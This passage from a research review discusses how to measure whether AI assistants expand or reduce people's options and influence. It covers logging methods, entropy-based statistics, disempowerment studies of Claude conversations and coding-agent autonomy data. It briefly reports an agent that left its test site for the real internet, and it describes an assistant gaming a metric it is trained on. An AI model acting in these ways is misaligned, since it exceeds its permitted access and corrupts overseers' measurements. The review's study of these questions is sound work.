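Companies often release a product in one city before another, which allows a comparison between the two. Suppose the share of evenings people spend at a venue they chose themselves falls from 90 to 70 per cent in the first city after the assistant arrives, and from 88 to 83 per cent over the same months in a city still waiting for it. The estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points, because 5 of the 20 points would probably have been lost anyway. This assumes that the share would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the assistant, and that people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of it. The first assumption fails if the company starts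 where habits are already changing fastest, so it should choose the order at random if it can. The comparison city must still be waiting for the assistant, because the effect may keep growing in a city that already has it.

### Taking assistants away for two weeks

Researchers can randomly assign people to give up an AI assistant, even people who use one every day. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States, 84 per cent of whom used it mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. They wanted to study established users because experiments that introduce people to AI can show only what happens to new adopters. In observational studies, users and non-users may already differ in other ways.

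A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers relied on participants' own reports for use of other assistants on phones. Of those who finished the study, 81 per cent of the two-week group and 92 per cent of the one-day group complied fully. But 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14 per cent of the two-week group, perhaps because the bonus for complying was $5.71 for one day and $80 for two weeks. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout.

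The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and reported seeing more people in person. In a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent working.

The experiment did not measure what participants could achieve with or without AI, or how much the outcomes depended on their own actions. People can work the same hours but finish fewer projects, or finish the same projects in another way. In about 8 per cent of written answers, people in the two-week group described turning to friends, family or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. An option that seems to depend on an assistant may therefore remain without it if somebody else can help.

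The sample also includes only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who would lose the most options without it had good reason to decline.

The study's closest measure of personal influence was a questionnaire about autonomy. The groups' scores did not differ significantly at the end of the two weeks, but at the follow-up the two-week group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher. The questionnaire measured how people felt, which can differ from how much influence they had.

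## How could both effects be computed from a log?

Suppose a coin decides which volunteers get an assistant, and both groups keep records of their evenings. A researcher could turn those records into separate figures for the prior domain and the added domain in five steps:

1. Cut the records into episodes. An episode starts when a person sets out to get something and ends after a fixed time, whether or not they got it.
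2. Label each episode with the goal the person pursued and with every goal on a fixed list that came true.
3. Sort the goals into the two domains by what people manage without the assistant.
4. For each domain, compare how often people got what they pursued with how often chance would have given it to them.
5. Compare the results with those of the group that had no assistant.

The statistic for the fourth step comes from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. The sorting into domains is an addition to their work.

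The length of an episode affects the result. If an episode lasts a month, the woman planning her evenings alone may visit both the café and the garden. Both venue goals are then met whichever one she had, so her influence can't be seen in the record. A ten-minute episode would end before anything happened. Abandoned attempts have to stay in the data, because leaving them out would inflate the success rate.

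A goal belongs in the prior domain only if, without an assistant, pursuing it makes it more likely to come true. A high success rate isn't enough to show this. Without an assistant, people who want jazz always get it, but people who want techno get jazz too, so jazz doesn't belong in the prior domain. The researcher should also sort the goals with one part of the no-assistant data and measure the loss with another. Otherwise, a goal that people attained by luck would enter the prior domain, and the end of that luck would look like a loss.

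Comparing the same users before and after they start using AI is risky. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), people who had used the company's AI model Claude for at least six months had a 10 per cent higher success rate than newer users, and their choice of tasks did not explain the difference. The longer-term users may have learned by practice, or early adopters may have been more skilled from the start.

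### The satisfaction floor

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call their statistic the satisfaction floor:

floor = d(P || K/N)

P is the share of episodes in which the pursued goal comes true, N is the number of goals on the list, and K is the average number of them that come true in an episode, whether or not anybody was pursuing them. The function d is the binary relative entropy, which is zero when its two arguments are equal and grows as they move apart:

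d(p || q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The formula can be explained with two sets of cards, one showing each episode's goal and the other its outcome. When each goal is paired with its own outcome, a share P of the pairs match. If the goal cards are shuffled, an outcome that fulfils K of N equally common goals matches its new goal with probability K/N, so the expected share of matches is K/N.

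Goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal and what happens, is a relative entropy that measures how strongly an average episode distinguishes the real pairs from shuffled ones. Recording only whether each pair matches discards some of that evidence, so it can't make the real and shuffled pairs easier to tell apart. The remaining evidence is d(P || K/N), so the floor can't exceed goal revelation, which can't exceed channel capacity.

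If an assistant fulfils the same goals whatever people pursue, shuffling the cards changes nothing, so P equals K/N and the floor is zero. This holds even when goals overlap, a case where individual power can be above zero for someone the assistant ignores. On the list of 14 overlapping goals, an assistant that ignored the woman and always booked techno at the café gave her 1.58 bits of individual power. That booking fulfils three of the 14 goals every time, so P and K/N are both 3/14 and her floor is zero.

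The formula also gives a positive value when people get what they want less often than they would by chance. An assistant that always books the wrong venue out of two scores d(0 || ½), or 1 bit, the same as an assistant that always books the right venue. A researcher therefore has to report whether P is above or below K/N.

### The four evenings

Suppose the woman is equally likely to pursue any of six goals on a single list: two venues and four kinds of music. Every evening fulfils one venue goal and one music goal, so K is 2 and K/N is 1/3. Alone, she can attain either venue, and jazz plays regardless, so P is 3/6. With the takeover assistant, she always gets the music she pursues and gets the venue she pursues half the time, so P is (4 + 2 × ½)/6, or 5/6.

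| Situation | P, all six goals | Floor, all six goals | Floor, venue | Floor, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1/2 | 0.085 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Obedient assistant | 1 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 5/6 | 0.77 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Ignoring assistant | 1/3 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The pooled floor is about nine times as high with the takeover assistant as with no assistant, and it doesn't show that she has lost control of the venue. The last two columns treat each domain as its own list, with K/N at 1/2 for the venue and 1/4 for the music. The figures in these columns match those from the chain rule.

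These figures measure influence. To measure options, the researcher can count how many goals on each list came true at least once. With the ignoring assistant, that count rises from one kind of music to four, although both floors are zero.

### An invented log

Real data would be less tidy. Suppose 600 people each plan one evening, and half of them, chosen at random, get the takeover assistant. Before starting, each person names the one thing they care about that night. To keep the arithmetic simple, exactly 50 people in each group name each of the six goals. Venues are occasionally full, the assistant sometimes fails to find a quartet, and two people who want folk and have no assistant find a folk night by chance.

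| Goals | Got it, no assistant | Floor, no assistant | Got it, takeover | Floor, takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | 96 of 100 | 0.76 bits (0.54 to 0.88) | 53 of 100 | 0.00 bits (0 to 0.05) |
| Music | 52 of 200 | 0.00 bits (0 to 0.02) | 184 of 200 | 1.47 bits (1.25 to 1.64) |
| All six | 148 of 300 | 0.08 bits (0.03 to 0.14) | 237 of 300 | 0.63 bits (0.50 to 0.76) |

The brackets hold 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by applying the formula for d to both ends of the Wilson interval for each success rate. They start at zero where the Wilson interval includes the chance rate. The top row shows that people lost influence over the venue, with a drop of 0.49 bits even between the nearest ends of its two intervals. Someone who saw only the bottom row would miss this loss and conclude that the assistant had increased people's influence.

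Four failures in a hundred reduce the venue floor from 1 bit to 0.76, because the number of bits falls steeply once an outcome stops being certain. The success rates therefore belong next to the bits. They are also easier to understand, since most people can picture a fall from 96 to 53 per cent.

The floor can drop even when influence doesn't. If an assistant always swaps folk and techno and nobody notices, P for music is 1/2 and the floor drops from 2 bits to 0.21, although each request still leads to a different kind of music. A table of what people wanted against what they got would show the swap.

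The intervals require independent episodes, so each person contributed only one evening. If ten people had contributed thirty evenings each, each person's habits would make their evenings similar, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the intervals indicate. The usual remedy is to recompute the floor many times, each time on a random sample of people with all their evenings, rather than a random sample of single evenings.

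### Small samples exaggerate influence

A researcher might prefer to estimate the mutual information between goals and evenings directly, by treating the frequencies in the log as the true probabilities. This plug-in estimate is too high on average, because a small sample always contains some accidental pattern. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the error:

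bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats

Here r and s are the numbers of categories in the two variables, n is the number of episodes, and a nat is 1.44 bits. With six goals, eight evenings and 300 episodes, the bias is 0.084 bits. With this bias, an assistant that ignored everybody would appear to leave them with about as much influence as the pooled floor gives the woman when she is alone.

Bâ illustrates the problem with a simulated motor insurance portfolio that has three driver age classes and four claim classes. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. In samples of 100, the plug-in estimate is too high by about 0.03 nats, three times the true value. Subtracting the value given by the formula removes most of the error, and Bâ recommends doing so for samples of up to 200.

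Subtracting one condition from the other doesn't cancel the bias. If two kinds of evening occur without the assistant and eight occur with it, the bias is 0.012 bits in the first group of 300 and 0.084 bits in the second. The assistant would seem to add 0.07 bits of influence merely by adding variety, which is the confusion the researcher is trying to avoid.

The satisfaction floor is much less biased because it reduces each episode to a yes or a no. Its bias is about 1/(2n) nats, the same as for a two-by-two table. That is 0.0024 bits for 300 episodes and 0.007 bits for the 100 venue episodes in each group of the invented log.

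To test whether there is any influence, one can multiply the plug-in estimate in nats by 2n and compare the result with a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. The test's threshold already allows for the estimate's bias. With six goals, eight evenings and 300 episodes, an estimate below about 0.12 bits is compatible with no influence at the 5 per cent level.

### When the outcomes don't fit in a table

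Most requests to a real assistant are free text, and so are many of the results. In such cases, researchers often train a neural network to make the estimate, as Myers and colleagues did for effective empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates the same quantity from text logs, but it measures the influence of an AI agent rather than a person.

Contrastive estimators give the network one person's request and M candidate outcomes, one real and the rest drawn from other episodes. The better the network picks out the real one, the higher the estimate. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proves that the average score is a lower bound on mutual information. That average can't exceed log₂ M bits, because picking one item out of 64, for example, demonstrates at most 6 bits. Raising the limit by 1 bit requires twice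 as many candidates, and therefore more computation.

The estimate also falls short when the true value is below the ceiling, as Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. The obedient assistant, for example, gives the woman 2 bits over the music. The network is given her request for a quartet and four candidates, the real one and three from random other evenings. Each of those three has a one-in-four chance of also being a quartet, which the network can't distinguish from the real one. Because of these ties, even a perfect network would produce an average estimate of only 1.32 bits with four candidates and 1.97 with 64. For a true value of 2 bits, Ryu and colleagues give lower maximums of 1.19 and 1.93, but this example exceeds both, so their limits can't hold in general.

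The ceiling distorts a measured loss more than a uniform error would. Suppose an assistant reduces the number of equally likely outcomes under someone's control from 4,096 to 1,024, which cuts their influence from 12 bits to 10. With 64 candidates, the estimate from a perfect network would be 5.98 bits before and 5.94 after, so the 2-bit loss would be measured as 0.05 bits.

Ryu and colleagues reduce the problem by adding an "anchor", a case in which none of the candidates is the real outcome. The network then has to learn how much more likely an outcome is given the request, not just which candidate is most likely. Putting that ratio into the definition of mutual information gave the most accurate estimates in their tests.

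No method of estimating mutual information is best in every case. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared several kinds on artificial data with known values between 0 and 10 nats. Every estimator they tested gave results that were too low when the true value was high. In a typical configuration, the average error of the contrastive estimator fell from 3.07 nats with 100 samples to 1.09 with 2,000, but only to 1.07 with 10,000. Simple methods based on the distances between neighbouring data points did better than contrastive ones when each variable had few dimensions. This is another reason to reduce a log to a few well-chosen categories before estimating anything.

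### What a log can certify

A cleverer estimator can't remove the limit entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any procedure that takes n samples and reports a figure that, with 99 per cent confidence, the true mutual information is at least as large as. They required this guarantee to hold for every possible distribution of the data. With 50 samples or more, such a procedure will, at least 96 per cent of the time, report no more than

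2 ln n + 5 nats

The limit is about 24 bits for 300 episodes and 47 bits for a million, so more than three thousand times as much data only roughly doubles it.

Part of the proof resembles the birthday problem. If 300 people receive 300 different texts, the texts may have come from a few hundred thousand possibilities or from a practically unlimited number. Repeats would be rare in both cases, so the log would look the same. A cautious procedure has to allow for the smaller number, which limits how much variety it can certify. Mutual information can't exceed the variety of the outcome, so the same limit applies to how much influence the procedure can certify.

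The result doesn't affect the evening example, where the maximum is 3 bits, but it does rule out a guarantee that a user's prompt contributed hundreds of bits to an essay. Xie and colleagues get figures that large by trusting a language model's probabilities. This is an assumption about the distribution, so the theorem doesn't apply. McAllester and Stratos similarly suggest estimating two entropies with models and subtracting one from the other. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee and may be too high or too low.

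The satisfaction floor is small enough to certify from a log because it never exceeds log₂ N bits for a list of N goals, or 2.58 bits for six. But it can't detect influence over anything that isn't on the list.

### Goals that a model infers

People named their goals in advance in the invented log, but an AI model would probably have to infer them in a company's real log. Anthropic has already had Claude make similar inferences from anonymised transcripts, including how long each task would take a person without AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Such estimates could help sort goals into domains, but they are guesses about what people could do alone, not observations of them doing it.

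Random labelling errors make the floor too low. If the model mistakes one venue goal in ten for the other, the woman's floor when she is alone drops from 1 bit to 0.53. The floor is still a valid lower bound, but if labels are less accurate for one group than for the other, labelling will account for part of the difference between the groups. That is likely here, because people planning an evening alone don't type requests. Asking both groups the same question before they start avoids the problem.

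A more serious error arises if the model is shown how the episode ended, because it may infer that someone who went to the café wanted to go there. If it labelled every episode this way, the ignoring assistant would score a full bit for the venue. If it labelled half of them this way and the rest correctly, P would be 0.75 and the score would be 0.19 bits. The model should therefore be shown only what the person wrote before the outcome.

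It should also be given only what the person wrote before the assistant's first suggestion. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to choose which of two venues to propose, the woman adopts that venue as her goal, and the assistant books it. The floor is then 1 bit, even though the coin decided the venue. The calculation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that people's goals are settled before the interaction and do not depend on the assistant's policy.

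Correct labels still don't prove influence. The floor is again 1 bit for the assistant that ignores the woman's requests but follows the same weather forecast, and for one that has learned her tastes and makes bookings without asking her. In both cases, the floor is closer to Sen's opportunity aspect than to control. Researchers could avoid both problems by paying volunteers to pursue randomly assigned goals, since neither the weather nor a person's history predicts a random draw. Random assignment would also make all goals equally common, as the formula requires. But paid volunteers may try more or less hard than people pursuing their own goals.

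### Goals that people stop forming

After some months with the takeover assistant, people may stop wanting a particular venue because wanting one doesn't help them get it. Suppose that 90 of the 100 people with venue goals in the invented log now want a kind of music instead, and the assistant works as well as before. Ten people still want a venue, and five get it. Of the 290 who want music, 267 get it. The overall success rate rises from 79 to 91 per cent. If K/N is kept at 1/3, the pooled floor rises from 0.63 bits to 1.04, although the assistant has not improved and people have given up the one kind of goal it didn't help them reach.

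Analysing the domains separately prevents the false gain but leaves little data in each. With five successes in ten, the 95 per cent interval for the venue floor runs from 0 to 0.21 bits. Reporting how many people in both groups pursue each goal would show that venue goals had become rare, but it wouldn't explain why. Some people may have resigned themselves, and others may be relieved to have one fewer decision to make.

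Individual power still counts a goal that nobody holds any more, because the measure relies on a model of how people would pursue that goal. Heitzig and Potham assume that an assistant's past behaviour affects what people do now only by changing the situation they are in. If the model is wrong about how discouraged people would act, the log contains no data to correct it.

The opposite approach is to weight each goal by how often people pursue it. The derivation still works if one replaces K/N with the share of matches after shuffling the real goals. But a rare goal then has little effect on the result, as with effective empowerment. If the woman wants the garden on 96 per cent of evenings and always gets the venue she wants, her venue floor is only about 0.12 bits. Weighting the two venues equally raises the floor to one bit, but in a log of 300 evenings that figure would depend on about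 twelve visits to the café.

### The list, and why not to train on it

Like individual power, the floor depends on which goals are on the list. Dividing the music into eight kinds instead of four would raise an assistant's maximum score for music from 2 bits to 3. Adding an opera house that nobody can book would reduce the woman's venue floor when she is alone from 1 bit to 0.33, because a third of the goals would always fail. Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out this kind of effect for individual power. The list therefore has to be the same in both conditions. It should also include goals that people pursue without the assistant, because a list drawn from the assistant's log would leave out whatever people had stopped asking it for.

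Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor as a way to monitor deployed systems and warn against using it as a reward, because training a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. In the evening example, for example, an assistant could propose goals before people had formed their own. It could also lower K. With all six goals on one list, the obedient assistant scores 1.58 bits, because someone who asks for the garden also gets some kind of music. If it booked the garden without music, and booked a quartet at some third place when asked for a quartet, only the pursued goal would come true. K would fall from 2 to 1, and the score would rise to 2.58 bits.

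## What have studies of real usage measured?

The main studies of how people use AI assistants have measured things such as how often people accept suggestions, how long an AI system works unsupervised, and whether a conversation might mislead someone. They have not split outcomes into a prior domain and an added domain.

Much of the interest in such figures comes from a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues about what they call gradual disempowerment. They expect AI systems to displace people from more and more roles in the economy and culture. They argue that as institutions depend less on people, people will find it harder to keep those institutions in line with human values. Such a slow process would show up in trends before it showed up in any single event.

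Some people who want to track AI empowerment complain that the proposed indicators don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone let AI write all their code, the share of code written by AI would be the same whether programmers had lost control of their software or were building more of what they wanted than ever before.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

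Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure disempowerment more directly. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on the Claude.ai website during one week in December 2025. By their definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
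- their actions are out of line with their values.

Values here are lasting principles, not passing preferences. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature. It might also draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

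Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could have one of these effects. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and knows more than the patient, which creates potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor doesn't disempower the patient. They counted disempowerment as actual when the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user who had sent a message drafted by Claude and came back to write "it wasn't me".

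A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% |
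| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had made inauthentic value judgements | none found |

The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5 per cent on health and less than 1 per cent on software. The definitions explain part of this gap. Help with a technical task counts as "none" for distorted actions, so a programmer who lets Claude settle every detail of a program would hardly show up in the figures.

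To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for risk factors such as vulnerability. Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74 per cent of these 350 cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. Agreement within one level is a loose test, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except those labelled "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to reveal rare errors. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 per cent of the conversations that passed the screening, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could account for all of it. The screening could also make the rates too low, because it wrongly removed about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

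### Disempowerment with capacity intact

This definition concerns what happens to people, while the formal measures concern what people are able to do, so they can disagree. Suppose the obedient assistant wrongly tells the woman planning her evening that the garden is closed. She asks for the café and gets it. Her channel capacity is still 3 bits, because a request for the garden would still work. But she is disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, because she has a false belief. Individual power can reflect the loss if the model of her behaviour includes that belief. She would never ask for the garden, which rules out four of the eight evenings and reduces her power from 3 bits to 2.

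A person can also lose influence without being situationally disempowered. Suppose the takeover assistant tells her openly that it picks the venue by tossing a coin. She has lost all her influence over the venue, but she is not situationally disempowered, because her beliefs are accurate and liking gardens is hardly a lasting principle. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars as disempowerment if people have satellite navigation instead, although that loss reduces what they could do without the technology.

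The study's rates measure neither people's options nor their personal influence. The rating for potential distorted actions comes closest to measuring influence, since it records value-laden decisions that people hand over to the AI. But it doesn't depend on whether the person could have overruled the AI, and the study doesn't measure what people gained.

### Trends and approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. However, the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes,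 fewer users have reason to complain about them, and personal conversations could make up more of the remaining rated conversations.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average in rated conversations where users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values or made inauthentic value judgements. Users may approve of what they haven't yet recognised as a mistake, or they may really want to defer to the AI. The ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

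Approval matters because developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to approve of them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used a standard preference model to choose among 32 replies to each. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore and relied on their own accounts. Participants linked their continued use to feeling more able to act, and this feeling often outweighed their concerns about accuracy. Such accounts can reveal uses that a log would miss, but they measure only perceived influence.

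### How much people leave to coding agents

An AI agent is a system that can act through tools, for example by editing files or running commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. New users let it work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

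Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) against 5 per cent for new users, so they may not have lost control. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Such an interruption is evidence of influence, but its absence could mean either that the user was satisfied or that nobody was watching. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

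Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions may mean that people were giving up control, or that the agent needed less correcting.

Approval rates depend heavily on what people are asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for individual actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic, which is defending a change to its own product, takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands. The rejected plans suggest that many of the same users influence what the agent sets out to do.

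Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automatic check replaces requests for approval, unless the user has chosen another setting. This change will complicate later comparisons, because a further rise in autonomy might reflect the new default as much as users' trust.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports the usage statistic closest to a share of influence. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, an AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

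Like the human-contribution ratio, these percentages depend on the total, so they would change if the classifier listed small decisions in more detail. They also give a trivial decision the same weight as a crucial one. And they measure only the influence users exercised, since a user who left a choice to Claude might have been free to make it.

Whether making 20 per cent of the execution decisions is a loss of influence depends on the user. A software engineer working alone would make nearly all of these decisions, so they belong to the engineer's prior domain, and leaving four in five to Claude reduces the engineer's exercised influence there. An accountant who can't program had no such decisions to make, so making one in five is a gain in the added domain. The average combines both cases, but Anthropic could separate them, at least roughly, because it inferred the user's occupation in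 about 70 per cent of sessions.

In the study's sessions that changed code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests. The small gap suggests that many people outside software have gained options, but the study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how many of them could have written the code anyway.

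The results also illustrate why counting the agent's actions would be a poor measure of disempowerment. A prompt from someone with little knowledge of the task typically led Claude to take about five actions, while a prompt from an expert led to about twelve. If every action by the agent counted as lost control, experts would rank as the most disempowered users. Yet users with at least intermediate knowledge reached verified success in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with 15 per cent for novices.

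### An assistant that stops at decisions

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* learns to keep writing while the estimated probability of the whole passage stays above a threshold, then leave the rest to the programmer. It learns from finished programs, each cut at a random point, without user ratings.

Predictability stands in for low influence because of an inequality. Let A be the next token the programmer writes and S the later text, with everything written so far taken as known. Then

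I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S) ≤ H(A)

If the next token is easy to predict, H(A) is small, so the programmer's choice of it can't carry much information about what follows. But a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. The rule can therefore identify where influence must be low, but it can't guarantee that the assistant stops at a choice that matters.

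In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant had gone through the training, and the other was the same model without it, with each suggestion limited to 20 tokens.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
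| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The trained assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions than the untrained one, and people accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate. Asked to choose, 78 per cent said they would rather use the trained assistant. Based on the table, each person appears to have accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with about 21 from the untrained assistant. If accepted suggestions were of average length, the trained assistant supplied less than half as much text. The AI therefore contributed less even though people accepted its suggestions at a higher rate. That fits the aim of leaving decisions to the programmer, but the study didn't measure who made the decisions, and it reports no success rates for the participants' programs.

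The researchers also ran simulations in which a language model played the programmer on 554 problems. In this role, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 31.7 per cent of the suggestions from one trained assistant and solved 28.2 per cent of the problems. With an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens, it accepted more of the suggestions (53.7 per cent) but solved fewer problems (15.6 per cent).

An acceptance rate also can't separate help from deference. People may accept a suggestion because it is what they were about to type, or because they have stopped checking. The researchers introduced another score for the simulations, which is zero for a failed program and otherwise

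score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

In this score, the tokens read are the assistant's suggestions, and the tokens written are the programmer's own. The score corrects for suggestions that look good but don't work. However, it falls as the programmer writes more. A correct 400-token program scores 0.82 if the programmer writes it alone and 0.96 if they accept it from an assistant in one go. The score reflects success and saved effort, so it is closer to measuring options than influence.

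### The influence of the AI agent itself

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* adapts Myers and colleagues' way of estimating effective empowerment to records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw later. Neural networks score how well a later observation, o⁺, fits the agent's current observation, o, once with the agent's action, a, and once without it. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores for observations that really followed:

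estimate = average of [score(o, a, o⁺) − score(o, o⁺)]

This difference approximates log p(o⁺|o,a)/p(o⁺|o), the log of how much more likely the action made the later observation. The method compares texts as lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same position count as nearly the same. In text versions of a gridworld and a disc-moving puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

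They then tested four models on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with the reward that agents earned for completing tasks. The two had no clear relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because the difficult part of the tasks there was reasoning about prices. Across all four sites together, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for measures of the variety of states or actions.

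A high empowerment score didn't always mean useful control. One model scored well partly because it left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs. In a simulated customer-service job, smaller models scored higher than a larger one because they invented many different invalid commands and got a different error message for many of them. The method may be more useful for spotting moments when an agent gains access to something. When an agent typed valid login details, the average estimate was 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the negative estimate is an approximation error.

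None of these figures measures the user's influence, because the networks are not given the user's request. If the woman is equally likely to request any of the eight evenings, the obedient assistant and the ignoring assistant each have 3 bits of influence over her evening. The estimate would be more informative about her if both scores also took account of her request, a change the researchers did not test. The obedient assistant would then score 0 bits, the takeover assistant 1 bit and the ignoring assistant 3 bits, which is how much her request leaves open in each case. But a takeover assistant that always booked the café would also score 0 bits, because its choice of venue never varies.

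### Tests with simulated users

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how assistants respond to invented requests. One language model wrote 500 requests for each of six behaviours, and another marked the replies by taking off points for listed faults. The table gives the average scores of 25 models, the newest from 2025.

| Behaviour | What a high-scoring assistant does | Average |
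|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a preference for palindromes, even at the cost of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to a user who wants the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
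| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models scored higher on some measures and lower on others. On clarifying questions, four of the latest models scored between 62 and 81 per cent, while twelve older ones scored below 10 per cent. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

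To check the automatic marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. The marking model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, so people differ about which replies support human agency.

The six behaviours affect options and influence in different ways. A clarifying question should increase the user's influence over the result. Encouraging learning may increase what the user can do without the assistant. An assistant that declines to make a decision leaves it with the user, but also removes the option the user asked for, having somebody else decide. An overall average would mix these gains and losses. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. They tested only single replies, so the benchmark can't show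 whether a user who gets a refusal makes the decision alone, asks again or turns to another assistant. They suggest randomised trials, for example in education, of how these behaviours affect people.
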